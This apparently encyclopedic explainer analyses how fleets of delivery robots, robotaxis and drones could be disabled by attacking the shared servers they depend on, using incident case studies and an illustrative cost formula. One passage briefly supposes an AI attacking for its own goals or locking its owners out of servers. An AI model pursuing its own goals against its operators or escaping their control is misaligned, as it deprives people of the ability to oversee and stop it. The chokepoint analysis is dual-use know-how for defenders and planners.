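# Disabling AI-controlled machines by attacking the computers they depend on

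## What are AI-controlled machines, and what does it mean to disable them through a network?

An AI-controlled machine is a physical machine directed by software that perceives its surroundings and decides what to do next. Delivery robots, driverless cars and many drones are examples. A large force of such machines could be hard to fight, because an opponent would have to catch, block or break each one. But the machines in a fleet, meaning a set with the same maker or operator, usually run the same software and rely on the same servers. An attacker who broke into those servers might stop many machines with a single attack, which could be easier than overpowering them.

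In *What Will Happen When Killer Robots Get Hijacked?*, a 2018 reader discussion on the technology site Slashdot, one commenter argued that anyone who wanted to take over an autonomous army would attack central command, because it would be an easier target than individual drones. Another replied that military drones had pilots but no such central computer, and that a break-in at Creech, a US airbase from which crews fly drones, would mostly disrupt the contracting system. Neither offered evidence. Such an attack works only if some shared computer has enough authority over the machines to stop them, and whether one exists depends on the machine.

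### One robot's working day

Serve Robotics, a Californian company, operates sidewalk robots that deliver restaurant meals. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report that a listed US company files with its regulator, puts the fleet at over 2,000 robots at the end of that year, compared with over 100 in its *Form 10-K* for 2024.

One sidewalk robot uses a Jetson Orin as its main computer, according to *Robotics and Edge AI*, a page by the supplier, NVIDIA. The computer receives data from cameras, ultrasonic sensors and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. AI models running on the computer identify sidewalks, traffic signals, pedestrians and vehicles, and predict where the moving ones will go. Below the AI models, firmware (built-in software) runs hardware such as the motors and modem. These onboard systems let the robot drive along a sidewalk at up to 11 miles per hour without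 outside instructions.

The robot still depends on delivery platforms such as Uber Eats and DoorDash for orders. Their systems exchange status information and delivery requests with it. When the robot reaches the restaurant, it waits outside, and the staff receive a message, often on the tablet they already use for deliveries. They load the food, and when the robot reaches the customer, the customer unlocks the cargo bin with the delivery app or a code.

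Remote human supervisors can watch the robot by video over the mobile network. They help at intersections, or when the robot cannot get past something. This is called remote assistance, in which staff advise or direct a machine that cannot resolve a situation on its own. The robot drives itself for parts of the journey, so one Serve Robotics supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once. Starship, another maker of delivery robots, has a similar arrangement. WPI, a Massachusetts university where Starship runs a service, says human monitors can take control at a moment's notice. These robots therefore have a channel through which someone elsewhere can legitimately tell them where to go, which is relevant to hijacking.

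At night the robot returns to the depot, where staff recharge and maintain it, and upgrade it when necessary. Serve improves its AI models through frequent software updates. Many makers send such updates to their machines remotely, or "over the air". In *SoK*, a survey of humanoid robot security, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) write that robots have weaknesses that older models of machine security do not fully capture, partly because of these update channels and ordinary networked software such as the Linux operating system.

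Operators often run the servers behind such services in the cloud, which usually means renting space on someone else's machines. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's glossary, *Explore Terms*, defines cloud computing as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources.

One lunch delivery can therefore involve the robot's own computer, a mobile network, a supervisor's workstation, the operator's servers, a delivery platform, a restaurant's tablet and a customer's phone. Breaking into the customer's phone might open one cargo bin, while breaking into the system that supervises the fleet, or the one that supplies its software, might reach every robot that depends on it. The whole claim depends on this kind of shared infrastructure, meaning the computers, services and links that many machines rely on.

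### Flaws, and programs that copy themselves

Every break-in needs a vulnerability, which can be more than a software bug. The glossary entry *vulnerability*, from the US standards institute NIST, includes weaknesses in a system, its security procedures and its internal controls. A robot that accepts new software without checking who made it has a vulnerability, and so does a company that forgets to cancel a departing engineer's password.

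An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, often a piece of code. Developing a reliable exploit can take much longer than finding the vulnerability.

Viruses and worms are malicious programs that copy themselves. People often call both viruses, but IEEE, the engineers' professional body, distinguishes between them. A virus attaches itself to a program or document and spreads when a person runs or opens the infected file. A worm spreads across a network on its own by exploiting flaws in the services it finds there. The difference matters for robots because nobody opens email attachments on a delivery robot. A virus could easily get into the operator's offices, but code that spread from robot to robot would most likely have to be a worm.

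A botnet is a collection of compromised computers under one remote controller, whom CISA calls the bot master. Botnets usually consist of home computers and cheap connected gadgets, but a fleet of robots under an attacker's control would also meet the definition. The attacker might not need a self-copying program to take over the fleet. If the operator has a server that delivers software to every robot, whoever controls that server can use it to send their own software to all of them.

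### From intrusion to physical effect

Stopping a company's machines takes several more steps than stealing its data. The four broad stages are entry, spread, effect and recovery.

Entry means getting into a computer connected, directly or indirectly, to the machines. An attacker might trick an employee into giving up a password or exploit a flaw in a server that faces the internet. Serve Robotics tells investors that its security risk is higher because many of its staff and partners work remotely, some outside the United States.

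The first computer an attacker breaks into rarely has authority over the machines. Spread means moving from that computer to one that does, and learning how the machines operate. Most of what researchers know about spread comes from industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in factories, power grids and similar plants. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) explains that attacking these systems takes a campaign rather than a single breach, because attackers must first gain access and then gather enough information to plan the effect they want. It therefore divides an attack into two stages. *The control system kill chain*, an article in the trade magazine ProcessOnline, describes the first stage as espionage, closely modelled on how intruders enter ordinary office networks, and the second as the attack on the control system itself, which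 is inherently harder.

Triton, malicious software that attackers planted in the safety system of a Saudi industrial plant in 2017, shows how long the chain can be. CyOTE (2025), a case-study series from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, breaks the attack into about twenty techniques. Near the end, the attackers hid from detection, removed their traces, communicated over commonly used ports and protocols to blend in, and stopped a service. The loss of availability came only after these steps, and it led to a loss of production and revenue.

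The effect occurs when something changes in the physical world. Wyman, in a paper from the same laboratory, describes impacts that cascade from the computers into the machinery, with the most serious ones on the physical side. He also notes that both unauthorised commands and the inability to issue commands have led to significant damage. An attacker who only prevents operators from issuing commands can still do harm if the process needs their attention.

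The effect of an attack depends on how long recovery takes. If engineers can restart the servers and the robots then come back online automatically, the attack disables them for only a few hours. If the attacker has corrupted the firmware so that a robot no longer starts or accepts updates, someone may have to go to each one with a cable. Serve had 380 employees at the end of 2025, about 49% of them in operations, or roughly eleven robots for every member of the operations staff. Those employees can handle a few breakdowns a day, but they would have much more difficulty if 2,000 robots failed together.

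### Stopped, cut off, damaged or hijacked

Disabling a machine means stopping it from doing its work, whether for minutes or permanently. An attacker can do this without taking control of the machine, though news reports about "hacked robots" often conflate the two. It helps to distinguish four outcomes.

In the plainest case, the machine stops. In the Triton case, the plant certainly shut down, and its owner lost production. The security company Dragos maintains that the attackers wanted to remove the plant's safety functions and kill people, and that they failed. Their intent is less certain than the shutdown, because intentions are hard to prove from code and Dragos sells protection against this kind of attack.

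A machine can also keep running but lose its coordination with other machines or with the people in charge. If an attacker cut the link between the delivery platforms and Serve's fleet, the robots could still drive, brake and avoid pedestrians, but they would receive no delivery orders. Something similar happened in 2000, when a man sent false radio commands to sewage pumping stations in Maroochy, Australia. CyOTE (2025) lists denial of control and loss of view among the effects, meaning that the operators could not properly command their pumps or see what the pumps were doing.

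A third possibility is damage. Maroochy is also an example of this, since CyOTE lists property damage among the results, but the harm came from sewage that the pumps released into the surroundings more than from damage to the machines. An attacker could also target the machine itself, for instance by driving a motor beyond its limits or overwriting its firmware. The advantage for the attacker is that damage remains after the intrusion ends, and restoring clean software does not repair a broken part.

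Finally, an attacker can hijack a machine and make it obey their commands. *Hacking Robots* (2017), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, reports a demonstration in which researchers took over robots' cameras, speakers and movements. Most of the evidence for attacks on robots still comes from demonstrations. In 2025, Surve and colleagues could not point to any major, publicly documented cyberattack on humanoid robots, though they believe robots already on the market have real vulnerabilities.

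### Why stopping is usually easier than steering

Engineers generally give a machine a safe state that it enters when something fails. For wheeled machines, this is often standing still. Serve's robots have mechanical brakes that bring them to a complete stop if the power, electronics or computing fails. This is good engineering, but it also means that an attacker who can crash the on-board computer can stop the robot without understanding how it drives.

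Steering a robot requires much more than stopping it. The attacker has to send commands in a form the robot accepts, keep a working connection, know where the robot is and what is in front of it, and continue until somebody notices. The robot's own safety functions are another obstacle. If a remote supervisor puts one of Serve's robots at risk of a collision, the robot is supposed to override the command and brake. An intruder using a supervisor's stolen account would face the same check. He could probably send a robot down the wrong street, but to ram somebody with it he would first have to defeat software on the robot itself. These difficulties multiply with 2,000 robots in different places, so directing a fleet is far harder than stopping it.

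Cutting the connection may not stop a robot. Serve Robotics says data networks "frequently fail, slow down or get interrupted", so it keeps safety functions on board rather than relying on supervisors for them. A robot built that way could keep rolling after losing its link, at least until it reached a crossing where it needed help. Serve also says that some competitors' robots have only electronic brakes, which can become ineffective when power or computers fail, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. A drone whose flight computer fails in the air will probably fall, so disabling it may also destroy it.

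### Who would do this, and why

Criminals mostly want money. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files or systems until the victim pays, can hurt a robot operator badly because a fleet that cannot move earns nothing while the owner negotiates. A reversible stop suits the criminal better than damage, since the victim is paying to get the robots working again.

States may want to disrupt an opponent's economy or armed forces, or to gain access in advance and wait to use it. They have the resources for the long campaign that Assante and Lee describe, and they may prefer a lasting effect. In its annual report, Serve Robotics lists state-sponsored attackers as a risk, along with ransomware and misuse of access by current or former employees. The company says it does not believe cyberattacks have done it any material damage so far. Companies write these risk sections partly to protect themselves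 from lawsuits, so the list shows what lawyers consider possible but is weak evidence of what is likely.

An AI system could also carry out the attack, either as a tool used by people or in pursuit of its own goals. CISA's definition of an adversary does not yet cover the second case, because it includes only individuals, groups, organizations and governments.

In the last group, the attackers are people trying to stop an AI that they no longer control and that directs machines in the physical world. They would have little use for hijacking and strong reason to want a stop that lasts. They might own the servers, in which case they would need to break in only if the AI had locked them out. Both AI cases raise further questions, which are covered later.

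### What falls outside the network route

Some attacks defeat a robot without going through its shared computers. An attacker can fool its sensors, for example by shining laser pulses into a LiDAR so that it detects obstacles that aren't there, or fool its AI model with a printed pattern that makes it misread the camera image. Surve and colleagues find that most earlier research looked at isolated threats of these kinds. These attacks work even on a robot that has no software flaw in the ordinary sense, but the attacker generally has to put something in each robot's surroundings.

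Radio jamming uses noise to block a machine's radio link or satellite navigation. It is the closest alternative to a network attack because it can affect every machine within range at once. But the transmitter has to be nearby, and the effect normally ends when the transmitter is switched off or the machine moves out of range. An attacker using physical force, from a net to a missile, doesn't need to know anything about the software, but has to attack each machine or cluster of machines separately.

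These kinds of attack can overlap. Someone who corrupted the data a maker uses to train its AI model would be attacking the model, but the next software update would carry the corrupted model to the whole fleet. The network route is distinct because an attack reaches many machines through something they share, wherever they are.

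## Why might attacking shared computers be cheaper than overpowering the machines?

Physical force takes about the same effort for every machine, whereas breaking into a shared computer may take a great deal of effort at the start and then little for each further machine. The MarketWatch column behind the Slashdot discussion made this point for a general audience, saying that a hacker would not stop at hijacking one robot but would write a virus that spread to all the others. One reader replied that people are easy enough to bribe or threaten too, but an attacker needs a new approach for each person because people are not exact copies of one another.

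*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a paper on ordinary internet crime, makes a similar distinction between scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, and targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. Scalable attacks reach orders of magnitude more users. A targeted attacker can make up for this only by choosing victims who are worth much more than average.

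### The cost comparison

A simple formula shows when attacking the shared computers is cheaper than overpowering the machines. The dollar figures below are invented and only illustrate how the formula's terms combine.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of machines in the fleet | varies |
| c | cost of disabling one machine by force | $5,000 |
| F | fixed cost of the network attack, such as finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting into the right server | $2 million |
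| m | extra cost of the network attack for each machine in the fleet | $10 |
| q | share of the fleet that the network attack disables | 0.4 |

The network attack costs F + mN and disables qN machines. Disabling the same number by force would cost c for each one, or qcN in total. The network attack is therefore cheaper when F + mN is less than qcN, which is the same as

N > F / (qc − m), provided that qc is greater than m.

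The quantity qc is the spending on force that the attacker avoids, averaged over every machine in the fleet, including those the attack misses. If qc is smaller than m, no fleet is large enough to make the network route worthwhile. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives an example from online fraud. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

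The share q is the product of three shares: the machines the attacker can reach, the part of those that have the flaw, and the part of those that the operator fails to defend in time. If 80% of the robots are online, 80% of those run the flawed software, and the operator fails to defend 62.5% of those in time, then q is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.625, or 0.4. The last share depends heavily on how fast the attack spreads.

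### A worked example

With the invented values, qc is $2,000. Subtracting m leaves $1,990, and dividing $2 million by that gives a break-even point of about 1,005 machines. Serve Robotics' fleet of about 2,000 robots would be well above it. If the attack disables only 5% of the fleet, qc falls to $250 and the break-even point rises to about 8,333 machines, far more than Serve has.

The cost of force matters as much. A military drone may be very hard to bring down, but two people could probably tip over a sidewalk robot. If force cost only $50 a machine, the break-even point with q at 0.4 would be 200,000 machines. The case that attacking shared computers is cheaper is much stronger for machines that can run away, fly or shoot back.

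So far, the comparison has treated a hacked machine and a destroyed one as equal losses. But engineers may get a hacked robot running again in days, while replacing a destroyed one may take months. Suppose hacked machines return in 3 days and destroyed ones are replaced in 60. Each hacked machine then counts as 3/60, or 0.05, of a destroyed one. Multiplying qc by 0.05 reduces it from $2,000 to $100, and the break-even point rises from about 1,005 machines to about 22,200. If q is also 0.05, the break-even point rises to 800,000 machines, and if m were then a few dollars higher, there would be no break-even point.

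Whether this correction applies depends on how long the attacker needs the machines disabled. An army that needs a swarm of drones grounded for one night loses nothing if they fly again three days later. But if the attacker wants to keep a fleet out of action for two months, a three-day outage is a poor substitute for destroying it with missiles.

### Why the whole fleet can fail at once

Attacks on shared computers also change the kind of loss the owner faces. For example, an owner might have 1,000 robots, each with a 1% chance that an attacker disables it in a given year.

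If the causes are independent, as when thieves or vandals attack robots one at a time, the owner loses about 10 robots in a typical year. The chance of losing more than 20 is roughly 0.15%, and the chance of losing all 1,000 is too small to matter. Suppose instead that every robot depends on one update server, and that the only danger is a 1% chance each year that an attacker captures it and stops them all. The average loss is still 10 robots a year, but the owner loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and all 1,000 robots in the remaining one.

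This is correlated failure, in which many machines fail together because they share a cause. An operator's own record is a poor guide to this risk, because an operator with this server would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without such a failure. Twenty spare robots would cover almost any year of independent losses, but if they take their software from the same server, the attacker stops them too.

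### The monoculture argument

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument about ordinary computers in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). Windows then accounted for 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States. Geer and colleagues called this a monoculture, the farming term for planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Their main fear was "cascade failure", in which each infected computer attacks others. They argued that worms such as Slammer and Nimda spread so quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers".

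Backup computers protect well against random faults, but Geer and colleagues pointed out that backups do little against a cascade, since an attack that can reach them all will exploit the same flaw in each. To keep systems diverse, they proposed that no operating system should make up more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

They also explained that flaws stay open after the maker has issued a fix because ordinary users often don't know how to install it, and operators of critical systems hesitate to change anything that works. The fix for the flaw that Slammer used was six months old when the worm struck. A robot company might also hesitate, because a bad update could itself stop the fleet. In the formula, monoculture raises the share of machines that have the flaw, and slow patching raises the share that the operator fails to defend in time.

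According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after co-writing the report. By 2014 his concern had moved from Windows to small devices and the chips that run them, as he wrote in a post quoted in Slashdot's *OpenSSL*. This later concern fits robots better because competing makers may buy the same onboard computer or use the same free software, so the N in the formula could include machines from several fleets.

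A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, added that monoculture attracts attackers. Unlike a plant disease, which strikes at random, attackers choose their targets, and they have more reason to choose a system whose failure would be spectacular. This affects how often people attack, which the cost formula does not measure.

### Replies to the monoculture argument

Two computers with the same operating system may still differ a lot. In *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, Aucsmith (2003) questioned what "essentially the same software" means when versions and configurations vary. Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the 2003 report, later accepted much of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) noted that the Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. The rest had different firewalls, antivirus programs,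 updates and settings.

That puts q for Storm at 1% or less. In the invented example, a q of 1% would raise the break-even point to 50,000 machines, and at 0.1% the attack could never break even, because qc would be only $5, less than the $10 for m. But Storm's possible victims had a huge number of owners, whereas a robot fleet usually has one, who has good reasons to give every robot the same settings and updates. A fleet is therefore probably much closer to a true monoculture than the world's PCs were.

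Lohn (2026) observes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that today's large automated attacks on a given target typically all fail or all succeed, because every attempt uses the same technique. This suggests that q will often be close to 0 or 1 for a uniform fleet. A planner's estimate of 0.4 may therefore mean a 40% chance of stopping nearly the whole fleet.

The other common objection is that diversity costs money. Replying to Geer in *Monoculture* (2003), Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets because this makes aircraft cheaper to buy, operate and maintain, even though a design defect could ground every aircraft of one type. A robot company with two separate software systems would need engineers who understood both, and it would have to test every change twice. Schneier thinks diversity could even reduce security, since one system that experts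 have locked down is safer than two that less expert staff look after.

Schneier argues that a second system would add very little protection, because South American potatoes owe their resilience to hundreds of varieties, and "two is little better than one". In *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, a post to a security mailing list, Cowan (2003) estimated that two different systems take about twice as much effort to attack as one and cost the defender about twice as much to run. This was an unmeasured rule of thumb, but the formula gives a similar result. If half the fleet runs each system, an attacker can spend F twice to stop both halves, or once to stop only one half. Either way, the break-even point roughly doubles, from about 1,005 machines to about 2,000.

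Whether splitting the 1,000 robots between two servers helps their owner depends on how much worse it would be to lose the whole fleet than half of it. If each half has its own server, with a separate 1% yearly chance of capture, the chance of losing at least half the fleet almost doubles, to 1.99%, but the chance of losing all of it falls from 1% to 0.01%. A city that relied on the robots for medicine might accept this trade, while a restaurant delivery company might not. The calculation assumes that the two captures are unrelated, but Cowan warned that an intelligent adversary, unlike a random fault, can deliberately target both servers.

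Software makers can get some diversity more cheaply. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would include code-scrambling to make it more resistant to viruses and worms, as eWeek reported. Such defences make copies of one program differ internally, so an exploit that works on one copy may fail on another, which lowers q or raises F. But they do little about a captured update server, because every robot is designed to accept software from that server, however much the robots' internal code differs.

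### The case against cheap attacks

The worked example assumed that $2 million would pay for a successful attack. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security, has argued that people underestimate this cost. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she accepts that a complex system gives attackers an advantage in principle, because it has so many flaws that the defenders are unlikely to find all of them first. But she attributes most successful attacks in practice to poor management by defenders and to the attackers' fairly simple goals. An organisation that keeps scanning for flaws and installing updates can reduce the attackers' advantage. In the formula, such management lowers the share of machines left undefended and raises F.

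Causing physical effects raises F further, because an attacker who wants to sabotage a machine in a particular way must understand the physical process as well as the computer. Engineers pass on much of that knowledge without writing it down, so the attacker may need spies on the ground. Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, a US-Israeli worm that sabotaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she estimates that it probably cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. She also estimates that it delayed the Iranian programme by less than three months.

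If F were $200 million instead of $2 million, the invented example would break even at about 100,500 machines. Few, if any, robot fleets are that large. But Stuxnet may be a bad guide to the cost of simply stopping robots. The political scientist Brandon Valeriano, who reviewed Slayton's work for the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, called the case a likely outlier. Slayton replied that Stuxnet deserves study because it achieved what many states want, and that her figures are order-of-magnitude estimates.

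Her own reasoning suggests that a shutdown should cost less, since she holds that an attack becomes harder as its goal becomes more complex. Stuxnet's designers wanted to covertly damage one kind of machine in one guarded plant. Someone who only wants to stop delivery robots can use cruder methods and does not have to stay hidden afterwards. However, Smythe argues in *Cult of the Cyber Offensive* that the skills needed to degrade a system's performance, as opposed to spying on it, favour the defence.

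Slayton compares the cost of attacking with the cost of defending, whereas the formula compares the costs of two ways of attacking. A network attack could cost ten times as much as the defence against it and still be far cheaper than sending soldiers after every machine. Governments also do not always look for the cheapest option. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so neither was likely to be fixated on what Stuxnet cost.

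#### Exploits wear out

Unlike a missile, which a factory can go on making, an exploit may stop working once defenders have seen it. *A Matter of Time* argues that, unlike other weapons, cyberweapons can do harm for only a limited time. Some fail before anyone uses them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* reports that about a quarter of exploits last no more than a year and a half, although another quarter last more than nine and a half years. It also cites research by RAND, a think tank, which found that within a year other people discover and publicly disclose almost 6% of a stockpile of unknown flaws.

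This changes how often the attacker has to pay F. Keeping a fleet down for 60 days takes twenty attacks if the operator recovers from each one in 3 days. If a single exploit worked all twenty times, the attacker would pay F once and m twenty times, and the break-even point would be only about 1,110 machines. If the operator closed the hole after every attack, each new attempt would cost another $2 million and the break-even point would be about 22,200 machines, the same as in the downtime example. Most of the extra cost that quick recovery imposes on the attacker therefore comes from having to find a new way in.

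DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash exploit and burn*, finds that zero-days, flaws that the maker does not yet know about, are becoming harder and more expensive to exploit. An attacker can sometimes avoid that expense by using a stolen password or, as Slammer's author did, an old flaw that the operator never fixed.

#### The attack may not work

The calculations so far assume that the attack succeeds. If it has only a one-in-four chance of succeeding and the attacker pays the full price either way, qc falls to a quarter of its value and the break-even point in the original example rises from about 1,005 machines to about 4,080. In practice, nobody knows the chance very well. Slayton doubts that analysts can predict it with useful precision, because each target is different and successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the cost. She asked an organiser of a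 US National Security Agency defence exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took. He said they did not collect that data and that the exercises were not realistic enough to be a good source of it. The results of using force are uncertain too, but an army can test a missile on a spare drone and expect a similar result the next day.

An attack is also less likely to succeed when it has to get through more layers of defence. Lohn models a target with n layers, each of which fails with probability p, so one attempt gets through all of them with probability pⁿ. With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, five independent attempts have about a 0.1% chance of a breach. With twenty such layers, an attacker would need about 21,000 attempts for the same chance. Extra layers therefore raise F in the cost formula, because the attacker has to pay for the failed attempts too.

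Lohn designed the model for future AI attackers whose attempts would differ from one another, and he describes it as a simplification of real systems. The model also depends on the layers failing independently. Their failures are correlated if, for example, one administrator's password opens the firewall, the staff accounts and the update server, because an attacker with that password can get through all three layers.

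Real defences can be much weaker than this, even in armed forces. *Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems*, a 2021 essay by Schneier and Tarah Wheeler, notes that many military systems contain the same foreign chips and code as commercial ones. An attacker may therefore be able to reuse work on civilian products, which lowers F. The essay cites a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that Pentagon testers routinely discovered mission-critical flaws in weapons under development, while some officials in charge dismissed the results as unrealistic. From such test results, Schneier and Wheeler predict that in a future war many weapons "could simply turn off and not turn back on again".

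## Which computers do robots, vehicles and drones depend on, and what happens when those fail?

An attack on a shared computer is useful only if the machines stop when they lose access to it. Many would not stop at once, because a robot or car that drives itself carries much of what it needs. The table shows what a typical delivery robot or driverless car depends on, though details vary by maker.

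| Dependency | What flows through it | Machines that share it | Seconds after losing it | Hours after | Weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-board computer | Sensor readings in, motor commands out | One | Machine brakes and stands still | Staff restart it or tow it away | Out of service until repair |
| AI model on board | Camera images in, planned movements out | One, but the whole fleet has identical copies | Machine stops | Staff reload the model | Out of service until the maker supplies a working copy |
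| AI model in a data centre | Camera images out, instructions back | Up to the whole fleet | Machine finishes its last instruction and waits | No work | Owner needs another model or data centre |
| Login and identity service | Passwords and digital keys | Fleet, staff and customers | Usually no effect | Logins expire, and staff lose access | Machines and servers stop trusting each other |
| Message server | Orders, positions, alarms | Fleet or region | Machine continues its current job | No new orders | Operator must build a replacement |
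| Fleet manager | Jobs and routes | Fleet or building | Robotaxi continues, simple warehouse robot stops | Machines stand idle | No service |
| Update server | New software, models and maps | Fleet | No effect | No effect | Flaws stay open, maps go out of date |
| Remote assistance | Questions and video out, advice back | Fleet | No effect unless the machine needs help | Stuck machines pile up | Operator cuts back the service |
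| Maps | Lanes, kerbs, signals | Every machine in a city | No effect, since a copy is on board | New road closures are missing | Errors wherever roads have changed |
| Satellite positioning | Radio signals giving time and position | Every receiver in the area | Machine falls back on cameras and motion sensors | Position may drift | Same |
| Mobile network | All traffic between machine and servers | Every machine and phone in the area | Machine carries on or pulls over | No orders, advice or updates | No service without another network |
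| Power | Charge for batteries, current for servers and phone masts | District or city | No effect | Batteries run down, masts fail | Fleet stops |

The login service checks who is asking for access. The message server passes short messages between the machines and the operator's other computers, and the fleet manager assigns jobs to the machines.

In most rows of the table, the machine keeps working for the first few seconds, so an attacker who only switches off a server may wait hours for a visible effect. A fleet can run for weeks without its update server, so capturing that server is far more useful to an attacker than switching it off.

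### How much each machine does on board

A robotaxi does nearly all its driving itself. Cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, constantly compare readings from LiDAR, radar and cameras with preloaded maps (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). Errors in such maps can stop a service. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, suspended operations in August 2024 because of a map fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

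Waymo's remote staff advise its cars but do not steer them. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). An intruder with an ordinary agent's account should therefore have limited power over a car. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven US companies about their remote staff, and all claimed that their driving systems would reject dangerous advice. The office doubts this, citing a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car.

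Many warehouse robots decide much less for themselves. The simplest ones carry shelves across a fenced floor, and central software called a fleet manager plans their routes so that they do not collide. In mid-2025 Amazon announced an AI model called DeepFleet to coordinate its warehouse robots, which by then numbered a million. A simple robot that loses its fleet manager has to stop, because it cannot tell which aisle is free. But the fleet manager can run on a computer inside the warehouse, and an attack on that computer would then stop only that warehouse.

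Humanoid robots vary most in where the AI model runs. Surve and colleagues describe robots with onboard AI chips and middleware, which is software that passes data between the robot's programs. Some makers run the whole AI model on those chips. Figure, a Californian robot maker, said in February 2025 that its Helix model ran entirely on the robot, using a large part to interpret the scene and a small, fast part to control movement.

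Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced a month later, split the work between a large model in a data centre and a smaller one on the robot. The round trip took about a quarter of a second, so the data centre sent several movements at a time and the robot carried them out while it waited for more. A robot built this way runs out of instructions almost as soon as the link fails. In June 2025 Google DeepMind announced a version that needs no link, so two humanoids that look alike may react differently to the same server failure. A humanoid also needs its on-board computer to stay upright, so cutting power to that computer may make it fall over, whereas a wheeled robot would stop.

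Crews fly large military drones such as the American Reaper over a satellite link. If the link fails, the aircraft follows a route the crew loaded earlier. Small attack drones increasingly fly the last part of the flight on their own. Auterion, a drone-software company, said in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits that let a drone keep following a target after jamming cuts off its pilot. The kits make drones less dependent on the radio link but also put the same software on thousands of them.

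Ukraine's forces relied on a shared service, SpaceX's satellite internet network Starlink, although one Slashdot commenter had argued that military drones have no central computer to attack. On 24 July 2025, a software fault cut Starlink connections for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said that Starlink was down along the entire front and that units had carried out missions without their video feeds. The drones could still fly, so the outage mainly hurt coordination.

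### San Francisco: too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may ask remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

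In a filing to its California regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours after traffic signals began failing around noon. At about 3 pm the company began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 pm requests rose well above normal, answers slowed and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

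Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people retrieved the rest manually. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a page by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. The same page reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is probably the number of stops, not cars. Waymo adds that ordinary congestion may have caused some of the 1,593 stops, so the dark signals probably caused fewer.

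Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide to help 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. That is enough when cars need help at different times. Suppose, for illustration, that each request takes one minute, so 70 agents can answer 4,200 an hour. If 5,000 requests arrive in an hour, 800 are still waiting at the end of it, and a car that asks then waits more than eleven minutes. At any shared help desk, the queue keeps growing as long as requests arrive faster than staff can answer them.

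Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for such failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). But extra staff would not help a car that cannot reach them, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* says that when cars lost contact with their base, most pulled over and parked, but 63 stopped in intersections to wait for commands.

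The last figure is doubtful because Waymo's count of manual retrievals includes cars parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the number of requests, but some cars may well have lost their connection too. An attacker could try either to cut the connection or to create a situation that makes hundreds of cars request help at once. The second method requires no access to Waymo's computers.

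According to the transportation authority, at least three of the stopped cars hindered emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line, and the mayor could not reach the company at first, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company magazine investigation.

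Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes address the cause of the December backlog, but other problems can still affect many cars at once. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026.

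### Wuhan: more than a hundred cars stop

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped on main roads and elevated highways in Wuhan. Police said the first calls came at about 8:57 pm, gave a system failure as the preliminary cause and reported no injuries (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*).

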